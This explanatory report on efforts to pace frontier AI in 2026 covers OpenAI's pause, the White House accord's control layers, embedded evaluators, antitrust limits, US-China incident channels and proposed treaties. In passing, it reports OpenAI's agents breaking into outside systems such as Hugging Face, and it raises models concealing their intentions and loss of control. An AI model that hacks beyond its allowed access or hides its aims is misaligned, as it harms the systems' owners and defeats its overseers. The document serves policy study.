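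In the terms of *Coordinated Pausing*, OpenAI found a danger and stopped, but no rival was obliged to stop with it. OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had passed. This is reasonable for a security fault, which a company can find and repair. It would work less well for a model that might be concealing its intentions, because outsiders would have to trust the company's judgement about a problem nobody yet knows how to measure. That trust was already strained. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported during the conference that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

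### The White House accord

On the same day, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

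1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

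The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards for AI safety.

This arrangement resembles how banks and other large companies manage financial risk. It should make warnings harder for managers to ignore, because the board and an outsider would also hear them. But none of the layers limits how capable a model can be or how fast a company can build the next one, so a company could follow the accord and still race.

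The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Its text allows that laws might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The administration shows little sign of wanting to go further. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president spoke at the launch of preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. A few days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

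The US government can bind AI companies. Nolan notes that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks during the summer to comply with export controls. The export-control order constrained Anthropic more than any of the industry's joint promises, but the government published few rules with it, so other companies couldn't easily predict what would trigger another order.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

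A company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same, and the companies' main proposal for checking this so far is to use embedded evaluators. Under Amodei's plan, the evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. They would have desks, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too.

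By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best evidence of what this kind of access can achieve. The study produced an estimate that no one without inside access could have made, although Anthropic restricted both METR's access and the published report.

So the evaluators could investigate a specific question and publish an unwelcome answer, but Anthropic decided what they could study and what the public could see. METR didn't get to assess how Anthropic divides up its computing power, which many proposed limits depend on. One study at one company also can't show whether evaluators would notice deliberate cheating, or whether a company would keep them on after a damaging report.

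Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Bank supervisors, however, have the legal power to demand documents and order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. A law like the one Amodei proposes could give evaluators the same kind of independence. Without one, rivals could provide some of that independence by agreeing to admit the same evaluators on the same terms, so that no company could restrict access without the others noticing.

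### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without considering their benefits. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

AI companies compete largely by releasing better models. If they agreed to delay releases, customers would have to use older products for longer, while the companies saved money on research. A court could see this as an agreement to limit output, even if the companies said their reason was safety.

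Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court replied that the law doesn't allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. There is also good reason to be suspicious of agreements to slow down a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, an agreement that left the public worse off.

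Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter companies even from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem. It quotes a market-leading developer as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. A cooperative company in an assurance game should tell its rivals exactly this, but it can sound to an antitrust lawyer like an invitation to collude.

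On 18 September, days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the subscribers treat company leaders' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement between competitors.

The subscribers may find this hard to prove. Courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements, because rivals can react independently to the same events. The law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to act, as the employees' statement and much of Amodei's plan do. But even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Antitrust plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses, and with hundreds of millions of users, even a small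 loss per person would add up to a large sum. A cautious company lawyer might advise executives not to discuss the pace of development with rivals at all.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover talks about safety. Altman welcomes federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety. They are partly talking about different kinds of action. A company can tighten its security, admit evaluators or pause its own training without consulting anyone, as OpenAI did, but it would risk violating antitrust law if it agreed with Google and Anthropic not to train a larger model before a certain date.

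In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than legislation and could make joint testing and sharing incident reports much less risky. However, it would only describe what the government intends to prosecute, and customers could still sue. Trump's support for the accord's regular meetings has the same weakness, since a president's approval doesn't change antitrust law.

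Guidance is probably enough for modest cooperation on safety. For a joint slowdown, companies would be much safer if Congress passed an exemption or required them all to slow down. Only a requirement would bind a company that preferred to keep racing.

### Whether the leaders would gain

Even without an antitrust case, many people suspect the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down. The company had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doesn't think the industry, or Amodei in particular, should be trusted with self-regulation.

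Amodei answers that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years despite accusations of hype and regulatory capture, and has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act on its principles. Mowshowitz finds this record mixed, with some costly decisions in favour of safety and others against it. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That should reassure a company afraid to slow down, but is also close to what the critics allege.

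Which companies gain depends on the kind of limit. If every company must slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead and spends less to do so. If the agreement sets a ceiling on capability, the leader reaches it first and must wait while the others catch up. A leader that supported only proportional limits would therefore deserve more suspicion than one that also accepted a ceiling. Anthropic has given sound technical reasons for objecting to OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity, but it would probably also be among the first companies those limits stopped.

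Support from companies that are behind is some evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Amodei's plan merely protects Anthropic's lead. Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the plan, although a rule that did only that would hurt them. OpenAI also paused without any promise that its rivals would, and Altman said it would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time, so it hadn't given up raising money to compete.

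The charge is harder to answer when it concerns established companies as a group. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of testing a model at $25 million, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on training but could keep a small competitor out of the market. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by applying the rules only to the most capable models, which small companies rarely build.

Some of the companies' employees share Karpf's objection to self-regulation. In their comments on the July statement, Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding oversight because the risks are too serious for voluntary commitments, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should decide the pace of progress. Wolfe would first require companies to tell the public more about what they are training and using internally, since voters and politicians need that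 information to set the pace.

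## What the United States, China and other governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they have also agreed that people must take part in major military decisions. None of this limits how capable AI systems may become or how fast companies may improve them.

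### Agreements before 2026

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold formal talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later, but Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in wording that both governments published. In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in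 Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security.

### The May and September summits

President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Their officials had last held such talks in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the length of this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents there had been. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

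The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Their leaders had agreed to talk four months earlier. On METR's plot, the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles about every four months.

In Geneva, officials from the White House's national security staff and the State Department led the American side. In 2026, Bessent took charge, and AI became part of the trade talks. As a result, officials meet often to discuss AI and leaders pay attention to it, but the AI talks are also tied to disputes over tariffs and chips. The two countries' trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI talks might stop too.

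Xi visited Washington later that month. On 25 September, the White House published its account of what the two governments had agreed, and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
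| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The last row covers the incident channel, through which the governments would alert each other to serious AI incidents. Some people compare it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

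The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese government still calls it AI. When Bessent spoke about the "SI" dialogue in November, China's state news agency described it as a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). Trump uses the new term for all AI, so the two texts probably cover the same systems. But "superintelligence" normally means AI far more capable than people, so a future US government could argue that it had promised to report only incidents involving such systems.

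A more immediate problem is that neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear how serious an incident would have to be for the two sides to use the channel, or what they would tell each other.

The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought contacts between working officials could make relations more durable than the leaders' friendship alone.

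### What the leaders decided in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Reports differ on how firm an agreement they reached on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails". In a Reuters report published by The Korea Times as *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to work out joint safety measures, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

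These accounts are consistent if the leaders endorsed the idea of guardrails and left the content for later. BigGo Finance reports that they discussed superintelligence with strong interest but didn't define it specifically.

Bessent said in a television interview on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave two versions of the agreement. Under the first, people would always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". Under the second, neither country would launch a "major military operation" unless a person is involved.

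If people must be involved in every military decision, a drone may not choose its own target. A rule that covers only the launch of major operations would let a general approve an attack once and leave thousands of later decisions to machines. Bessent also said that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", which suggests that the leaders meant something closer to the narrower rule.

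Even the narrower version goes further than the 2024 statement, because it covers conventional forces as well as nuclear weapons. But its wording comes from an American official's interview, whereas both governments published the 2024 statement. It also limits only how countries use AI, so a country could follow it while training more capable models as fast as possible.

Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the declaration's subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the limits of international courts and the danger of nuclear war, and does not include AI.

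### Whether the dialogue and the channel are working

Bessent had said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

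It is unclear whether the November session took place. It was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). News reports from Shenzhen two days later describe the leaders' meeting but not a separate session for officials. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so either government could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. But that conversation lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, farming and Iran, which would not have left time to compare methods of testing models.

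The channel appears unfinished. In his speech, Bessent gave no opening date and didn't explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies.

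*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, would limit the channel to dangers that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and accidental effects across borders. The governments would deal with deliberate attacks on each other elsewhere, because a country is unlikely to report its own cyberattack. Officials would also send routine messages through the channel so that it works when they need it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, likewise want the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency.

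Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see some practical value in attending. The maritime talks are an encouraging precedent because they still exist, but politics has interrupted them. China cancelled them in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. A channel can also fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

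A government may also not know that an AI incident has happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had the evidence, not the US government. Washington could have warned Beijing promptly only if OpenAI had recognised the problem, reported it quickly and let officials share details that the company might have considered trade secrets. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese open-weight model and loses control of it, the developer and the Chinese government may not find out.

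### What Washington and Beijing say they want

Trump has supported guardrails and opposed regulation, sometimes within a day or two. In September he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He then spoke of agreeing with Xi on guardrails. These statements are consistent if Trump is willing to accept narrow arrangements with Xi but not international rules for American companies.

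Bessent wants to "de-risk, not to decouple" from China, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), and expects AI to require more joint risk management as it advances. But he told his New York audience that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". After Shenzhen, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, a slowdown that narrowed the lead would make the United States less safe, so Washington would have little reason to accept one unless it slowed China at least as much.

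At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and describes talks with Washington as a useful addition, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai.

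These proposals sound more favourable to an agreement than Trump's statements, but they wouldn't cap the capability of Chinese models or the speed of Chinese research. They also serve China's interests, because international rules would restrict the leading American companies first, and China can expect more support in the United Nations than in a group of rich democracies. The 2023 initiative's objection to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" is plainly about American export controls, so Beijing would probably ask for access to chips in return for accepting strict limits.

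Even so, Chinese officials may be sincerely worried. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that they had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Bessent worries instead about the danger from Chinese models. Each government can thus support safety in general while believing that the other needs to change.

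### Britain, the United Nations and other countries

Britain has proposed a compact on AI for the G20. The group is a sensible place to try because it includes most of the countries in the chip supply chain, among them the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and, through the European Union, the Netherlands. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, is not a member.

The compact looks unlikely to succeed in Miami if it contains firm rules. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. Trump, the host, rejected global regulation a month before the summit. A text about sharing test results or reporting incidents would have a better chance, since Trump has already accepted something similar with China.

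Most other countries have worked through the United Nations. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The United States opposed them. In September 2025, a White House adviser told the Security Council that the country rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's 40 members.

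The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and included a session of almost three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (United Nations, *Thematic discussion 3*). Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* that the UN's forum is making progress and that company leaders now have a place in such discussions.

These countries have other aims besides slowing the frontier, and often care more about those. Many poorer countries care more about getting computing power, training and a share of the benefits, and they could see a slowdown as a way for those who already have AI to keep it to themselves. The European Union prefers binding law, and its AI Act places extra safety duties on developers of the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the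 threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The duties apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, but they don't stop anyone from training a larger model.

Britain, Japan and several other allies also work with the United States through a network of government institutes that test AI models. The network could help develop shared measurements, but China doesn't belong to it. A deal between the United States and China alone would be simpler and would cover nearly all the computing power used for frontier training. But it would depend on chip suppliers in countries that had no part in writing it. After Shenzhen, American allies were already uneasy about Trump's closeness to Xi and Putin.

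### How far an incident channel is from an agreement to slow down

An agreement to slow AI development would need a limit, a way to measure it, a way to check compliance and some consequence for breaking it. The incident channel has none of these. It requires each government to communicate after an incident, but not to restrict its AI development beforehand.

The hotline would also do little to reveal cheating, because it relies on governments to report their own problems, and a government that was secretly racing would have no reason to do so. Lasting restraint depends on detecting cheating quickly, and the hotline would not speed up detection.

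The channel could still change how the two sides see the danger. In the worked example, a side that sees little danger in racing will race whatever its rival does. If reports of serious incidents convinced it that the danger was greater, both sides might come to prefer joint restraint. Honest warnings would also give each government some evidence that the other keeps its promises. But a government might suspect its rival of exaggerating an incident to slow it down, or take the report as a sign that the rival's models had become more powerful.

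The Cold War gives some idea of how long the next steps might take. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. The test ban came quickly partly because they had been negotiating for years, and because each side could detect most forbidden tests from outside the other's territory. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation. That agreement is a closer model for AI than the hotline because it specified what the two countries had to report.

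AI negotiators lack both the years of preparation and an easy way to detect a forbidden training run from abroad. This makes the planned exchange on testing more important for a slowdown than the channel itself. If American and Chinese experts agreed on how to measure a dangerous capability, their governments would have a basis for setting a level that triggers action, even if they weren't ready to promise what they would do when a model reached it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told ThePrint that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring safety incidents would be an important starting point. Joint monitoring would go much further than the two governments' published commitments, because they would have to look at the same evidence instead of waiting for each other's reports.

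## Proposed treaties and other state-level designs

The United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on AI development, but researchers have drafted several arrangements they could adopt. One would stop progress well short of today's frontier until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe. Another would let AI improve slowly and delay superintelligence until about 2040. More modest proposals would require approval for large training runs or set an agenda for talks between the two governments. The United States could also slow down without China.

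### A treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a 15-article treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. They set the treaty's limits low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

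Any country could join, but the United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which they could later enlarge. The Council could act only if both countries agreed. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them. A technical body would run the system day to day. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

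The rules for a training run would depend on its size.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The outright ban would start at a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. Between 50 and 100 models were already above the ban's threshold in mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

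Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster would be of little use for a prohibited run. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and the Council could cap how many the world makes each year.

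The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would gradually defeat a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Some advances also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions would cover research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medicine or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

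Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign their proposed agreement, so they suggest gradual steps. The two leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Later, the governments would set up secure communication channels, confidentially disclose their most important AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. Trump and Xi agreed to an incident channel in September 2026, which belongs to this later stage, but they have not announced a promise about cyberattacks.

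The treaty would have no end date. Governments might lift its restrictions once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and controls against misuse were strong. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack its AI facilities.

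The draft's numbers are already becoming outdated because they reflect the algorithms of mid-2025, when Scher and colleagues considered models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP safe and wanted a margin for progress. If efficiency has tripled each year since, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in December 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, which is how much DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. To keep the original margin, negotiators would have to start from a lower limit.

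### Plan A: reaching superintelligence in 2040

The AI Futures Project, which also proposed the four domestic options for pacing, presents its recommendation in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) as a story about how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

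Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the project, and hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* describe the main steps:

1. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming AI models convinces an American president that the race is out of control. The president proposes a deal, and China accepts.
2. Both countries declare where their chips are and stop training new models while they negotiate.
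3. They move nearly all their chips to data centres that the other side can audit. Companies resume training but must publish their research.
4. From the early 2030s, companies build stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause when AI matches the best human experts. Millions or billions of these AI systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.
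6. Around 2040, once people are very confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over a few critical decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

Other countries with major AI programmes or chip suppliers would join later. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Under "total research transparency", companies would publish their training methods and what happens in their research data centres, but customers' conversations would stay private. Publication would expose dangerous practices and let slower companies catch up, so no single developer could gain an overwhelming advantage.

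Countries that can monitor each other's AI work may still disagree about what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes an example from the story. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees to a ban that also covers American companies. The critique argues that governments would not give each other such power over their economies without better rules for settling disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that the group would welcome a better procedure, and that even this kind of bargaining would be better than the present situation.

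The MIRI draft specifies that a large training run can't go ahead if the two countries' inspectors disagree about it. This is clearer than Plan A, but it also lets either country block the other's work for reasons unrelated to safety.

Plan A's timetable depends heavily on how quickly a secret project could advance using hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten gives two more reasons to finish within a decade or two. Arms control agreements often break down. For example, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, in 2023. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment that is easy to hide.

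If a deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if there had never been one. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if they started racing again, they might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the importance of this problem depends on how dangerous the race would be without a deal. If a race is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. If the risk is 10% because a shortage of computing power would keep progress gradual, the accumulated chips could cause the explosion in capability that the deal was meant to prevent. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that each country build its new data centres where its rival could disable or destroy them if the deal collapsed.

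The plan also assumes that China would want a deal because it is losing. But according to the critique, China may not believe that being a few months behind in AI would be fatal, since it leads the United States in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. The plan's author answered that whichever country is behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would want one more. This explains why one country might always want an agreement, but both must want it at the same time.

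*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with project head and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but considers every alternative worse. He would also now change the plan's order so that the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it.

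### Audits, containment and talks

A treaty could allow frontier development but require permission for it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and combines parts of them into a conditional treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

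The earlier proposals would begin regulation at widely different thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and a few add a third above which nobody could build them.

They also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. One writer quoted in the review assumes that governments will need convincing evidence of danger, such as a controlled trial showing that AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon, before they stop a company. Others want developers to provide evidence that their systems are safe before they continue. If-then commitments and OpenAI's common limits differ in the same way, and the choice would largely determine how strict a conditional treaty was.

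The conditional treaty would require less of governments than the MIRI draft and could start with existing institutions. But China would have to join the network of government testing institutes, or both sides would have to accept another auditor.

*Contain and Verify*, an essay by a former researcher on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, takes the point of view of a country that expects to win the race. If the United States built safe superintelligence first, China could still build its own later. A Chinese system that could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally would be a serious threat, however good the American system was. China has the same worry about the United States. Each country therefore needs the other to stay below certain capabilities, and needs a way to verify this. The essay notes that few people have studied how to do so. A government that plans to win the race would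 need much the same inspection methods as one that wants to avoid it, so both have reason to fund their development now.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published on 10 September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed an agenda for that month's dialogue between the two countries. The two governments would look for a way to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore other areas of agreement. The summit later that month produced an incident channel but no public definition of an incident, so the first item is unfinished. Sharing research could be harder, since much safety work also helps competitors.

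### Slowing down without China

The United States could limit its own companies while it is ahead. In August 2026, AI Futures estimated the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers use American models and algorithms. These estimates imply that China would advance at between a third and two-thirds of its present speed without American progress to draw on.

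On the same assumption, the lead of about three months that Raschka measured in December would give between four and a half and nine months. Scher and colleagues think the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone. These estimates are close enough to suggest that acting alone could provide time for a round of safety work, but not the decade in Plan A.

AI Futures sees other advantages in the United States starting alone. China might follow the American example because it also wants safe AI, and the United States would learn how to run a slowdown before having to negotiate one. If China got close, American companies could speed up again. A slowdown might even increase the American lead by giving companies time to improve their security. They can't yet keep out spies working for a determined government, so China might soon steal a model that they build quickly.

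Allies could extend the time available by selling China fewer chips and chipmaking machines. Tighter restrictions would slow China and could make it more interested in a deal. But they would also confirm its suspicion that American talk of safety is a way to stay ahead, which could make it less willing to trust a deal.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Parties | Limit | Duration | What must be true for it to work |
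|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | United States and China, then nearly every country | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and no research that makes general-purpose AI much stronger | No end date | Both governments fear superintelligence more than they want it, and can police research as well as chips |
| Plan A | United States and China, then other countries with AI programmes or chip suppliers | A capability ceiling that rises until AI matches the best human experts | About a decade, or longer if alignment remains unsolved | Secret projects stay small, and expert-level AI can safely work on alignment |
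| Conditional treaty | Member states, with AI safety institutes as overseers | No training above a compute threshold without passing audits | Pauses last while the risk is unacceptable | Auditors can recognise an unacceptable risk |
| *Contain and Verify* | United States and China | Neither side develops certain dangerous capabilities | As long as those capabilities are a threat | Each can confirm that the other is complying |
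| Center for American Progress agenda | United States and China | No cap at this stage | Continuing talks | Officials can agree on which dangers are urgent |
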